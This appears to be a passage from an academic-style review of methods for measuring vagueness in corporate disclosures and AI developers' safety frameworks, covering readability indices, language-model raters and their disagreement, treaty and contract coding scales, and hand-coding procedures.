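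StyleWriter rates the familiarity of more than 200,000 words on a scale from 0 to 4 instead of counting syllables, so common long words such as "company", "financial" and "interest" get a zero. Bonsall and colleagues tested the index with a series of controlled experiments and with the SEC's plain English rules, which were intended to make prospectuses more readable. The experiments are the stronger test because the rules asked for short sentences, the active voice and no legal jargon, which are much the same features that StyleWriter checks. A better score after the rules indicates that companies followed the advice, but not necessarily that readers understood more.

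Loughran and McDonald objected in their 2020 review that StyleWriter gives a middling difficulty score to "approximately" and "generally", two of the most common long words in annual reports. They also mocked some of the words with the top difficulty score, such as "alpinist", which did not occur once in four years of 10-Ks. This second objection is weak, because a word that never occurs cannot distort a score. They also note that the program's word ratings and its method of spotting jargon are proprietary, so other researchers can buy the software and rerun it but cannot see how it calculates its scores.

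Their last objection is that the Bog index measures style, which is not the same as readability. The distinction matters a lot for commitments. "We may act as we see fit" is short, active and jargon-free, so it follows all of the SEC's advice except the request for "definite, concrete" language. A program can't check for that as easily as it can count words.

The SEC's plain English handbook also recommends personal pronouns, and some researchers count words such as "we" and "you" as a sign of clarity. The example clause has two in Version 1 and three in Version 2. The third appears in "until we judge", where the developer takes over the decision from the outside laboratories. The clause therefore rates as clearer by this measure after the independent check is removed.

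### From readability to complexity

Both Fog and file size may reflect the company more than its writing. A drug maker's report is full of chemical names because of its products. A company that has made several acquisitions will have more to explain than one that has made none, even if the same lawyer writes both reports. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, a review of the field, finds that studies struggle to separate the complexity of language from other sources of complexity.

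Bushee, Gow and Taylor tried to separate obfuscation from the complexity of the business in managers' conference calls with analysts. They used the Fog index of the analysts' questions to predict the Fog index of the managers' speech. Analysts have no reason to obscure the company's business, so complicated questions suggest that the subject is complicated. The predicted part of the managers' score was associated with smaller differences in what investors knew about the company, and the unexplained part, which they attributed to obfuscation, was associated with larger ones. The method is hard to apply to annual reports because they contain no analysts' questions.

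Loughran and McDonald went further and concluded that researchers who measured readability had mostly been measuring firm complexity, and measuring it badly. Their 2023 paper defines complexity as anything about a firm that makes it harder to value. They start with 374 words that suggest such difficulty, including "leases", "swaps", "counterparties" and "lawsuit", and reduce them to 53 with a penalized regression, which drops words that add little to a prediction. Their measure is the proportion of words in a 10-K that are among those 53.

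Loughran and McDonald selected the words in their complexity measure for their ability to predict audit fees, unexpected earnings and share-price volatility. These outcomes help to distinguish complexity from size. Auditors charge more for both large and complex companies, but large companies tend to have smaller earnings surprises and steadier share prices, while complex ones should have the opposite. In a sample of filings that they had not used to select the words, companies that used the words more had higher values on all three outcomes. The measure outperformed the traditional alternatives, and they recommend using it together with file size. They left the Fog index out of the comparison because they considered it too flawed.

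The new measure's construct validity is also open to question. Words such as "bankruptcies" and "lawsuit", both on the original list, can signal trouble as much as complexity, and troubled companies also tend to have volatile shares and expensive audits. But the argument against judging a company's candor by its prose holds even if "complexity" is not quite the right name for what the measure captures.

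## Language models as raters

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Unlike word lists and readability formulas, it can interpret a word in its context, and it can follow instructions in ordinary English. Accounting researchers have used these models as raters in two ways. Some measure how much shorter a document becomes when the model summarizes it. Others describe a property, such as clarity or uncertainty, and ask the model to score the document on it.

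### Measuring what a summary leaves out

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, proposed the summary method. If a document has n words and its summary has n*, then

bloat = (n − n*) / n

A 10,000-word report with a 2,500-word summary has a bloat of 75%. The reasoning is that a good summary keeps what matters and drops only repetition, boilerplate or needless detail.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarize 1,790 MD&As and 8,537 transcripts of managers' calls with analysts, with no limit on summary length. They measured bloat as the share of the original length that the summary removed, and reported averages of 75% for MD&As and 69% for calls. Bloat was higher at companies that reported losses, and companies with more bloated disclosures tended to have wider bid-ask spreads. Of the Disney calls they scored, the most bloated was from November 2022, when the chief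 executive talked about a Halloween event after a bad quarter.

The paper reporting these numbers was withdrawn on October 9, 2025. The stated reason was that a co-author's replication did not support the reported findings. Anyone can still calculate bloat from its definition, but evidence that it measures anything useful has to come from other work.

The paper's theoretical argument for the formula has a separate problem. A language model calculates attention weights, which express how much each word in a text bears on each of the others. Kim and colleagues treat a word's average weight as its relevance, and describe the ideal summary as one that adds words in order of relevance until the next word would bring more noise than information. But they average the rows of the table of weights, and every row adds up to 1. In a text of n words, every average is 1/n, so all words are equally relevant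 and there is no order to add them in. Averaging the columns would allow the scores to differ. Even then, the model never calculates an ideal length. It writes its summary one word at a time, and the length depends on the model's training and the prompt.

Measured bloat may also depend on how the researcher feeds the document to the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo could handle only about 3,000 words at once, including its answer, so Kim and colleagues split each document into chunks of roughly 1,500 words, summarized each chunk and joined the results. A warning repeated in two chunks can survive in both summaries, so the measure can miss repetition it should catch. Chunk size could also matter. If a model tends to write about 300 words per chunk whatever the content, bloat would be about 80% with 1,500-word chunks and 94% with 5,000-word chunks.

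### Bloat in pay disclosures

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Burduli and Kramer applied the formula to the section on executive pay in American companies' proxy statements, which are documents for shareholders. They covered 7,786 firm-years (one company in one year) between 2011 and 2018. They split the text into chunks of 30,000 characters and prompted a small DeepSeek model for a "highly informative and detailed" summary with all major figures, policies and justifications. The summaries still left out 87.4% of the text on average. Half of the scores fell between 86.2% and 89.3%. This narrow range is consistent with chunk size and the model's habits determining much of the score.

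Burduli and Kramer asked whether companies use bloat to hide excess pay, meaning pay above what a company's economic circumstances predict. They measured pay in two ways and had complete data for 6,668 firm-years. The table gives the estimated coefficients on bloat.

| Comparison | First pay measure | Second pay measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each company with itself in other years (firm fixed effects) | 0.520, significant | 0.944, significant |
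| Companies in the same industry (industry fixed effects) | 0.152, not significant | 0.317, not significant |

A company tended to pay its chief executive more in years when its disclosure was more bloated, but companies with more bloat than their industry peers did not clearly pay theirs more. The margins of error in the second row are wide enough to include the estimates in the first row, so the second-row estimates don't rule out a link.

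The link between bloat and excess pay is small. When bloat was one standard deviation (3.3 percentage points) higher, excess pay was 1.7% or 3.2% higher, depending on the pay measure. Adding bloat to the first model raised the share of within-company variation it explained from 1.5% to 1.6%. Burduli and Kramer do not claim that bloat causes excess pay, and a change of chief executive might produce both unusual pay and a lot of legal detail in the same year. The researchers also found no significant relation between bloat and either the proportion of women on the board or having a chief executive who also chairs it.

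For the example clause, the score depends entirely on the summary. Suppose a model condensed Version 1 to "We will pause models meeting the biological-weapons threshold until two outside laboratories confirm safeguards, and publish findings within 30 days" and Version 2 to "We may pause models near the biological-weapons threshold". The summaries have 20 and 8 words, so bloat is 31% for Version 1 and 69% for Version 2. Version 2 is correctly ranked as more bloated because it has less content to keep.

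But bloat measures how much of a text is dispensable, and a vague promise such as "We may act as we see fit" has almost nothing to cut. If a developer added three pages on how laboratories test its safeguards, its document might score as more bloated, although outsiders could check more of its claims. The summary could also misstate a commitment with little effect on the score, for example by turning "will consider pausing" into "will pause".

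### Seven models and the same earnings calls

Asking a language model for a score is more direct because the researcher can define the property, but a different model might give a different score. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, tested this with one model from each of seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They chose inexpensive models, which researchers tend to use when they have thousands of documents to score.

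The texts were managers' answers to analysts' questions in 1,946 earnings calls that 501 large American companies held in 2024. The answers averaged about 3,900 words per call. The thirteen measures included sentiment, uncertainty, political risk and several aspects of corporate culture. Each model received the same prompts, which defined a property, gave a numerical scale and asked for a score, a level of confidence and a short justification. The prompt for management clarity, for example, defined low clarity as "vague language, evasive answers, excessive qualifiers, or failure to directly address issues".

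Boustanifar and Mansouri compared each pair of models by the rank correlation of their scores, which is 1 if the models put the calls in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average across all measures and pairs of models was 0.52. Sentiment had the highest average, at 0.85. Uncertainty averaged 0.64, management clarity 0.53 and integrity 0.32.

Some of the disagreement was over what counts as political risk. In a November 2024 call, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed the possible effect of import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call 0.75 for political risk, while Alibaba's gave it 0.00, although its justification mentioned the tariffs. Boustanifar and Mansouri attribute such cases to different implicit definitions of political risk. But their prompt had listed tariffs as an example, so Alibaba's model seems to have failed to apply the definition it was given.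 Anthropic's and Alibaba's models scored more than 99% of the calls at exactly zero for political risk, and Boustanifar and Mansouri excluded both from that measure.

The models' stated confidence did not help identify the reliable scores. About 30% of all scores had a confidence of exactly 0.80. When Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only the calls where both models in a pair were relatively confident, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48.

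Most of the disagreement between the models probably comes from the models themselves, not from ambiguity in the calls. Ambiguous calls should have divided human readers too, but disagreement between the models did not predict disagreement among analysts, larger errors in analysts' forecasts or unusual trading.

The choice of model could also change a study's conclusions. Boustanifar and Mansouri estimated how each model's scores related to share returns around the call. A climate-risk score one standard deviation higher was associated with returns between 0.4 percentage points lower and 0.2 points higher, depending on the model, and only the estimate based on Alibaba's model was statistically significant.

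### Why the counting rule did worst

Agreement was lowest, at 0.23, for the measure with the most exact definition. The models were prompted to count the same seven kinds of detail as Hope and colleagues, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words in the text. With a looser prompt for an overall impression of specificity based on the same categories, the average correlation was 0.54.

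The models made errors in both steps of the calculation, counting specific items and counting words. The median number of specific items per call ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. Word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice that number. DeepSeek's answers described estimating the word count by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.47.

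Language models do not run a counting routine unless they have a tool for it, and in the test they had none. A researcher should use the model only for the part that requires understanding the text, such as listing every deadline in a safety framework, and let an ordinary program do the counting and dividing. A person can also check each item on the list. This solves only part of the problem, because the seven models still disagreed about what to count.

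### Steady rankings and unsteady levels

If each model has its own quirks, averaging several should cancel some of them. To find out how far this works, Boustanifar and Mansouri split each score into parts:

score = overall average + call effect + model effect + remainder

Averaged over the thirteen measures, the call effect, meaning differences between calls that the models agree on, accounts for 34% of the variation in scores. The model effect, which is a model's tendency to score every call high or low, accounts for 33%. The remainder, which is particular to one model's score for one call, accounts for 32%.

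Let C, M and R be the variances of the call effect, the model effect and the remainder. Averaging seven models divides M and R by seven, which leads to two measures of reliability:

reliability of rankings = C / (C + R/7)

reliability of levels = C / (C + M/7 + R/7)

M is missing from the first formula because a model that scores every call 0.2 too high doesn't change the order of the calls. It does raise the average score, and a different set of seven models would produce a different average.

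| Measure | Average correlation between two models | Reliability of rankings, seven models | Reliability of levels, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 0.896 | 0.648 |
| Specificity, overall impression | 0.54 | 0.875 | 0.838 |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 0.797 | 0.706 |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 0.760 | 0.508 |
| Specificity, counting rule | 0.23 | 0.492 | 0.219 |

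At a reliability threshold of 0.80, the models' average scores ranked calls reliably on ten of the thirteen measures but gave reliable levels on only five. Among the ten, uncertainty has the widest gap between ranking reliability and level reliability. The models put the calls in much the same order on uncertainty, but 62% of the variation in the scores comes from some models giving consistently higher scores than others.

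Tracking a document over time requires scores on a consistent scale. Suppose two models score the example clause for vagueness from 0 to 1. Model A gives Version 1 a score of 0.3 and Version 2 a score of 0.5, while Model B gives them 0.6 and 0.8, an increase of 0.2 in both cases. But if a researcher scored Version 1 with Model B when it came out and Version 2 two years later with Model A, because Model B was no longer available, the score would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 and the vaguer version would look clearer. Averaging several models reduces this error, but some of it remains if the set of models changes.

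A ranking of developers' frameworks from clearest to vaguest can't replace absolute scores, because the ranking would stay the same if every developer loosened its framework by the same amount.

As with embeddings, the solution is to score all versions with the same models at the same time, so that each model's tendency to score high or low cancels out of the difference between versions. The researcher has to rescore the old versions whenever a new one appears, and replace all the scores when a model is retired. The rest of the scoring error doesn't cancel, and it matters more for successive versions of one document because they differ less than the calls of 501 companies do. If the variance in clarity were a quarter as large among the versions as among the calls, and this error stayed the same, the reliability of the rankings for management clarity would drop from 0.80 to about 0.50.

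### Newer models

The models in the main test were not the most capable ones available, so Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored a random sample of 250 calls with two models from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used the same prompts and scales and tested three measures.

| Measure | Correlation between the older OpenAI and Google models | Correlation between the newer ones |
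|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Management clarity | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Specificity, counting rule | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The newer models improved most on the counting rule. Their estimates of transcript length were much closer to the true length, and they were more consistent in the number of items they found. The correlation between their ratios and those of a conventional program that applies the same rule also rose, from 0.52 to 0.57 for OpenAI's model and from 0.44 to 0.65 for Google's. This is the study's best evidence that newer models are more accurate, because this measure has something close to a right answer.

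The gain was small for management clarity, which is more relevant to vague commitments. Both newer models' correlations with an established measure based on a list of evasive phrases stayed around 0.10. That measure is itself only a rough stand-in for clarity, so the mismatch doesn't show whether the models or the measure are wrong. The results for the newer models are correlations, so they don't show whether score levels have converged. Boustanifar and Mansouri also tested models from only two companies, without tools or extended reasoning, either of which might change the results.

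### Prompts, updates and prior knowledge

The wording of the prompt matters as well as the choice of model. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, labeled financial news headlines from 2019 as positive, negative or neutral with five OpenAI models and nine prompts. The prompts differed in ways that most researchers would consider harmless, such as asking for a different output format, telling the model to act as an expert in finance, or adding an instruction to think carefully or step by step. The size and even the direction of the estimated relationship between the labels and later share returns depended on the combination of model and prompt.

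They found similar instability when they labeled 10,000 bills from the US Congress by policy topic and related the topics to facts about each bill's sponsor. A researcher who wants to show that safety frameworks are getting vaguer could abuse this instability by trying prompts until one produced the trend and reporting only that one.

A company can also change a model after the researcher has settled on a prompt. One of the seven models Boustanifar and Mansouri used was "deepseek-chat", which has no version number in its name, so the provider could start using the same name for a newer model. If that happened between two rounds of scoring, a change in the model would look like a change in the text. Providers also retire old versions, so a later researcher may be unable to repeat the scoring. Boustanifar and Mansouri recommend reporting the exact model and version. Models with published weights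 are safer for long-running comparisons because a researcher can keep a copy.

A model's ratings may also reflect information from its training data that isn't in the document. If that data included news stories that a developer had weakened its policy, the model might rate the new version as vaguer. Boustanifar and Mansouri looked for a related effect in earnings calls by checking whether models disagreed more when their training data ended further apart in time, and found no relation. The risk is probably greater for safety frameworks because there are few of them and some have drawn a lot of comment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish frameworks, so their models would be rating their makers' policies. Removing names and dates would help, although a model might still recognize a well-known passage.

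A researcher can also show a model both versions together. The model's general tendency to score high or low then doesn't matter, because it processes both texts on the same occasion. This is an advantage over scoring each text separately. If asked what an outsider could check under Version 1 but not under Version 2, a capable model would probably mention the two laboratories and the deadline, whose removal the hedge counts missed. The order of the texts might affect the answer, however. Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly but fail when the same options are reordered. The researcher should therefore ask twice, with the versions swapped.

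### Correcting a model with a small human-coded sample

A model that is accurate on average can still produce a false trend. If its vagueness scores are always 0.1 too high, the trend is unaffected, because the same error applies to early and late versions. But if the scores are right for early versions and 0.1 too high for late ones, perhaps because newer frameworks use legal phrasing that the model misreads, the error adds a false increase of 0.1. Ludwig and colleagues prove that no general level of accuracy short of perfection makes a model's labels safe for every purpose, because the errors may be related to the variable the researcher is studying.

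Their remedy is an old idea in econometrics:

1. Score every passage with the model, and estimate the relation between the scores and the variable of interest, such as the year. Call the estimate β.
2. Draw a random sample of passages and have people score them carefully.
3. For each sampled passage, subtract the human score from the model's score to get the error.
4. Estimate the relation between the errors and the same variable. Call it λ.
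5. Report β − λ.

Ludwig and colleagues' displayed formula has a plus sign in the last step, but their definition of the error and their instruction to subtract both imply a minus.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a language model scores the vagueness of 400 passages, half from early versions of safety frameworks and half from late ones. The average score rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so β is 0.20. People then score 40 random passages from each half. The model's scores exceed the human scores by an average of 0.05 for the early passages and 0.15 for the late ones, so λ is 0.10. The corrected increase in vagueness is β − λ = 0.10, half the increase in the model's scores.

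The correction removes much of the incentive to try different prompts. Each combination of model and prompt makes its own errors, but after correction they all estimate the same trend, the one people would have found by scoring every passage. Because it uses all 400 passages, the corrected estimate can also be more precise than one based on the human-coded sample alone, but only if the model's errors vary much less from passage to passage than the human scores do. A poor model adds noise, and the researcher would do better to ignore it.

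Ludwig and colleagues assume that the researcher already has a satisfactory way of scoring the text but lacks the time to apply it to everything. For vagueness, that means having people who agree on what to score and how. With the correction, careful reading of a small sample can support estimates for tens of thousands of annual reports. Safety frameworks are few enough for people to score every version, so the model would be most useful for finding passages they had missed.

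## Coding precision and obligation in treaties, soft law and contracts

Scoring a document for vagueness requires agreeing beforehand on what counts as vague. Political scientists have defined vagueness for treaties and for soft law (declarations and guidelines that state norms but are not legally binding). Lawyers who study contracts must also define it, and they have asked why people choose vague wording.

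### Three separate scales

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, rate international arrangements on three scales. Obligation is how far the rules legally bind the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct they require, permit or forbid. Delegation is how much authority the parties give to outsiders, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rules. For each scale they list indicators in order of strength, which the table paraphrases and adds numbers to.

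| Score | Obligation | Precision | Delegation of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | | | Court with general jurisdiction and binding rulings |
| 6 | Unconditional, with clear intent to be legally bound | | Court with limited jurisdiction or access |
| 5 | Binding, with implicit conditions | Only narrow questions of interpretation | Binding arbitration |
| 4 | Binding, with reservations or escape clauses | Substantial but limited questions | Nonbinding arbitration |
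| 3 | Promise to try | Broad areas of discretion | Mediation |
| 2 | Recommendation or guideline | Standard that has meaning only in a specific situation | Organized bargaining |
| 1 | Explicit denial of any intent to be bound | Impossible to tell whether conduct complies | Political bargaining alone |

An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to outsiders. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on European security, is moderately precise, but its signatories made clear it was not legally binding.

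The scales can also track change over time. The Vienna Convention of 1985 bound its parties to protect the ozone layer, but mostly in general terms. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules, which raised precision while obligation stayed high and delegation stayed low.

None of the scales measures strictness, which Abbott and colleagues treat separately. In one of their examples, drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour might slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. Similarly, if a developer replaced the pause in Version 1 of the example clause with a pause of exactly one hour, its promise would be more precise but nearly worthless.

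Abbott and colleagues doubt that the scales can be fully turned into measurements, and their own article illustrates one difficulty. They describe the Helsinki Final Act as "moderately precise", but they rate its precision as high when they classify agreements by reducing each scale to high or low.

### A codebook for treaties

To compare hundreds of agreements, researchers need a codebook, which is a fixed list of questions with definitions of the possible answers. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) describes a project that codes a random sample of the more than 50,000 agreements in the United Nations Treaty Series. The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security. Coders treat each agreement as one unit and answer more than 500 questions about it. The questions and a glossary are public on The Continent of International Law's *Data Files* page.

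Coders train for nine months. Two of them read each agreement independently, and on average they disagreed on about 15 questions, or 4% of those with quantitative answers. This rate is low, but it is weak evidence that they coded precision consistently, because so many of the questions are factual, such as whether states can opt out of a provision. Disagreement about precision in every agreement would have added less than 0.3 percentage points to the average. Koremenos recognized that precision requires judgment, so she had a third coder go through the whole set looking only at precision, in order to apply one standard throughout.

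Koremenos left out agreements too vague to contain even potential criteria for judging performance, so the sample understates how vague treaties are.

Some scores will remain doubtful however well the coders are trained. In *Measuring International Authority*, Hooghe and Marks (2016) code delegation from the composition and powers of international bodies and their decision rules. When a score is uncertain, they record the reason, such as thin or contradictory information, an indicator that fits poorly, or disagreement among coders or secondary sources. Other projects can easily do the same, so that later users can see which scores to distrust.

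Climate pledges are a closer parallel to safety frameworks than treaties are. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement each government writes its own pledge and later replaces it with a new one. Some studies of environmental treaties reduce precision to a yes-or-no question, whether the text sets a specific target or quota. Applied to pledges, this code would treat the following two invented examples alike:

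> "We will cut emissions by 40% by 2035."

> "We aim to cut emissions by 40% by 2035, subject to national circumstances."

A separate obligation scale would put the second pledge about three steps lower. Coders should score each target separately, because one pledge can contain both a firm target and a loose one. With fewer than 200 governments to cover, a small team could read every pledge in full.

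### Vague wording as a compromise

In the working draft *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, Koremenos and Hong (2012) used 234 coded agreements to study why human rights treaties are less precise than others. The project coded precision on a four-point scale.

| Issue area | Very vague | Somewhat vague | Somewhat precise | Very precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (103 agreements) | 0% | 2% | 62% | 36% |
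| Environment (43) | 2% | 28% | 49% | 21% |
| Human rights (41) | 7% | 32% | 46% | 15% |
| Security (47) | 2% | 17% | 45% | 36% |

Koremenos and Hong argue that vague wording in human rights treaties lets states sign when they share a goal but disagree about the details, whereas a skeptic would conclude that states do not take the treaties seriously. Vague wording works only if no party suffers when another reads the text differently. If two superpowers agreed only to "reduce ballistic weapons", the one that cut more would be worse off than without a treaty, so arms control needs exact numbers. Vague wording can work for child labor because a state that protects everyone under 18 would still rather its neighbor protect children under 15 than do nothing.

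The American Convention on Human Rights contains a compromise of this kind. Its article on the right to life protects life "in general, from the moment of conception". The drafters added "in general" because 12 of the 23 member states of the regional organization permitted abortion in some cases.

About half of the human rights agreements involved disagreement over details without a need for exact coordination, compared with 16% of all agreements. Once Koremenos and Hong controlled for these underlying problems and for the number of parties, the difference in precision essentially disappeared. However, Koremenos and a student inferred the underlying problem from each agreement's goals and background research, and a coder who finds a treaty loosely worded may be quicker to conclude that it didn't need exact coordination. Different people coded the agreements' design, which reduces this risk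 but doesn't remove it.

This justification for vague wording does not apply well to a safety framework, because a single company writes it and has no other signatories to accommodate. Departments may disagree, but managers can settle the disagreement before publication.

### Rules and standards in contracts

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what is forbidden ("do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour"), from standards, which leave a court to decide after the event ("do not drive recklessly"). Large contracts mix the two. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) gives the example of the agreement under which the drug company Pfizer bought its competitor Wyeth. Until the sale closed, Wyeth had to use its "reasonable best efforts" to preserve its assets and keep its key employees. It also promised not to buy stakes in other businesses for more than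 $50 million each or $200 million in total. On the precision scale, "reasonable best efforts" scores 2 and the dollar limits score 5.

Surveys of takeover agreements usually code only whether each deal contains a particular phrase or exception. Many cover the material adverse change (MAC) clause, which lets a buyer withdraw if the target's business deteriorates seriously before the sale closes. In a survey by the law firm Nixon Peabody, the share of agreements with the loose phrase "would reasonably be expected to" in the clause fell from 52% to 15% in a year, while the share that left "material adverse change" undefined rose from 1% to 7%. The first change suggests more exact clauses and the second suggests vaguer ones, so neither count measures vagueness as a whole.

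### When a vague term pays

The conventional explanation for vague terms is cost. Vague terms take less time to negotiate and write than precise ones but are more expensive to litigate, so they can be cheaper on average when a dispute is unlikely. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, add that the parties can reduce the cost of litigation by agreeing in advance on matters such as who has to prove what, which makes vague terms more attractive.

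Choi and Triantis think that drafting costs cannot explain why MAC clauses are vague. A threshold such as a 15% drop in earnings is easy to write and check, and the lawyers in the Pfizer deal wrote plenty of dollar limits elsewhere. Choi and Triantis argue that litigation costs can be useful. Exact thresholds are imperfect measures of what the parties care about, because a share price can fall when the whole market does, and anyone can enforce them at little cost even when they misfire. A vague term makes the seller pay for a lawsuit, which it will do only if it expects to win.

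A simplified version of the argument works as follows. A buyer withdraws, claiming a material adverse change, and the seller decides whether to sue. Let S be the amount at stake, L the seller's legal costs and q the chance that the court decides correctly. The seller expects to win q × S if the buyer's claim is false and (1 − q) × S if it is true. It will sue over false claims and accept true ones if

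(1 − q) × S < L < q × S

With $100 million at stake and a court that is right 70% of the time, any cost between $30 million and $70 million has this effect. If the court is right only half the time, both limits are $50 million and no cost works. The argument therefore holds only if the court is correct more than half the time and costs are in the right proportion to the stakes.

By 2010 no buyer had persuaded a Delaware court, where many of these cases go, that a material adverse change had happened, but the clauses still mattered. After the buyer of the mortgage lender Accredited Home Lenders invoked one in 2007, a settlement cut the price from about $400 million to $295 million. Such cases show that the threat of litigation has value, but not that companies choose vague wording for the reason Choi and Triantis give. There are other explanations. A party that asks for exact terms may look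 as if it expects a dispute, bankers may earn their fee only if the parties sign, and lawyers have reasons to stick with conventional wording.

Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, turns such considerations into a series of questions for contract drafters. Thomas advises choosing the vague term if it gives a material strategic advantage, or if the precise term would reveal confidential information or send a bad signal. If the precise term would contain serious errors or let the other side get around it, Thomas also advises vagueness, in some cases with precise illustrations added.

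### Vague terms without a judge

The economic case for vague terms assumes that a court or arbitrator will eventually decide what they mean. In 2001 a Delaware court held that a material adverse change had to be "durationally significant". According to Choi and Triantis, this narrowed the possible readings of "material" somewhat but left plenty of room for dispute. Treaties follow a similar pattern. Koremenos and Hong cite an analysis of the same project's data in which agreements that gave an international body authority over disputes tended to be less precise.

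Abbott and colleagues point out that where no such body exists, the parties that vague norms are meant to restrain usually end up interpreting them. The same is true of a safety framework with no outside body to interpret it. Writing "appropriate safeguards" still saves the developer drafting effort, but no judge decides what the term means. There are also no lawsuits to filter out bad excuses, so the condition on L and q does not apply. This may differ where the law requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

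Precision may matter more when a text isn't binding. Koremenos and Hong cite James Morrow's study of prisoner-of-war agreements, which found that the clarity of the law affected whether enemies reciprocated each other's conduct when at least one side had not ratified the treaty. When both had ratified, clarity had no detectable effect. Warring states are very different from AI companies, but the result fits the idea that people who cannot sue need a clear text to point to.

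A developer may still have an honest reason to avoid an exact rule, because nobody can foresee every way a model might be dangerous. It could leave the standard vague and let someone else apply it, or follow Thomas and add examples to it, as in "appropriate safeguards, including at least tests by two outside laboratories".

### Scoring the example clause

On a strict reading, the obligation scale gives both versions of the example clause the same low score, because a company's voluntary policy is at most a guideline. But the promises are worded with different strength, so a coder can use the scale to rate how firmly the developer commits itself on paper, and needs to score the two promises separately.

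| Promise and scale | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause: obligation | 6 | 3 |
| Pause: precision | 4 | 1 |
| Pause: delegation | 5 | 1 |
| Publish: obligation | 6 | 1 |
| Publish: precision | 5 | 3 |
| Publish: delegation | 1 | 1 |

In Version 1, the developer "will" pause, and the open questions are limited, such as what it means for safeguards to "work". The laboratories resemble arbitrators because their verdict decides when the pause can end. In Version 2, "will consider" is close to a promise to try, and an outsider cannot tell whether the developer has considered anything. "May publish" creates no duty, and the developer judges its own safeguards.

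Other coders could reasonably differ by a step. "Appropriate safeguards" is a standard, so a coder might give the pause in Version 2 a 2 for precision. The delegation score of 5 is the most doubtful, since the laboratories decide only one factual question and the developer may be able to choose the laboratories. A coder following Hooghe and Marks would record that the indicator fits poorly.

Adding the scores together would be a mistake. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precision indicates strong legalization but can also indicate weak delegation, because exact rules leave the outside body less to decide. When governments negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States demanded precise definitions of each crime to limit the court's authority. Conversely, suppose a developer promised not to deploy any model until an independent board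 found its safeguards adequate. This promise would be less precise than Version 1 but would delegate at least as much. Outsiders might well accept that trade-off, but a total score would hide it.

The coded scores hold up in several cases where the word-based measures failed:

| Text | Word-based result | Coded result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 reworded to avoid "may" | No weak modals, the same as Version 1 | Pause still scores 3, 1 and 1 |
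| Version 1 without "within 30 days" | No named entities, the same as Version 2 | Only the precision of the promise to publish falls |
| Version 1 with "may pause" | Cosine similarity of 0.97 with Version 1 | Obligation to pause falls from 6 to 1 |
| Faithful rewording of Version 1 | Cosine similarity of 0.65, lower than Version 2's | No change |

The coder gets these clauses right by reading each sentence as a promise and asking who has to do what. A coder who reads only the clause will still miss a change made elsewhere in the document. For example, if the developer redefined the biological-weapons threshold so that only a far more dangerous model met it, the promise to pause would apply to fewer models, but every score for Version 1 would stay the same. The codebook also needs an entry for the content of each threshold.

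## Hand-coding small sets of documents

The obligation and precision scales can track a text over time only if different people apply them in the same way. The standard procedure for this is content analysis, in which trained readers, called coders, sort passages into categories that a researcher defined in advance. Other people who follow the same instructions should get the same result.

### From a document to a set of codes

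The researcher first chooses the unit, the piece of text that receives a code. For a safety framework, the best unit is a single commitment, in which one actor promises one action. A whole framework is too large, for the same reason that a whole climate pledge is. Sentences don't work well either, because one sentence can contain two promises of different strength, as in "We will test every model and, where appropriate, inform regulators." Coders may divide a text differently, so one person should mark the commitments and another should check the marking before anyone assigns codes.

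To compare versions, the researcher also pairs each commitment in the old version with its successor in the new one and codes any commitment without a successor as "removed". This catches omissions such as the lost deadline in Version 2 of the example clause, which the hedge counts missed. The researcher must list new commitments too, because a comparison that starts only from the old text would miss them.

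The next step is to write a codebook with rules for hard cases. One question might be "Could an outsider tell whether the developer kept this commitment?" Without further rules, coders would answer differently for a phrase such as "as appropriate". The codebook could require a "no" when the developer alone decides whether a condition holds, or when the promised action is only to consider something.

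At least two coders then practice on texts outside the sample, compare their answers and help revise the codebook. When only a dozen frameworks exist, they can practice on invented clauses or company policies on other subjects, because their agreement about a clause is no longer a fair test once they have discussed it.

For the real coding, the coders work separately and don't know who wrote a text or when. Otherwise, a coder who expects frameworks to get vaguer might read an ambiguous phrase more harshly in a later version. Deleting names and dates doesn't fully hide the source, because developers use their own terms, such as Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". The researcher can replace such terms with neutral ones and shuffle the commitments from all versions, then test whether the coding was really blind by asking the coders at the end to guess each text's author and date.

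The researcher measures agreement before the coders discuss their differences or have a third person settle them, because after a discussion the coders will agree on nearly everything, even if the codebook is bad.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The share of clauses on which coders agree is a misleading measure, because some agreement happens by chance. If two people label clauses "vague" at random nine times in ten, they will agree on 82% of them without reading a word. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes a coefficient that corrects for this:

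α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

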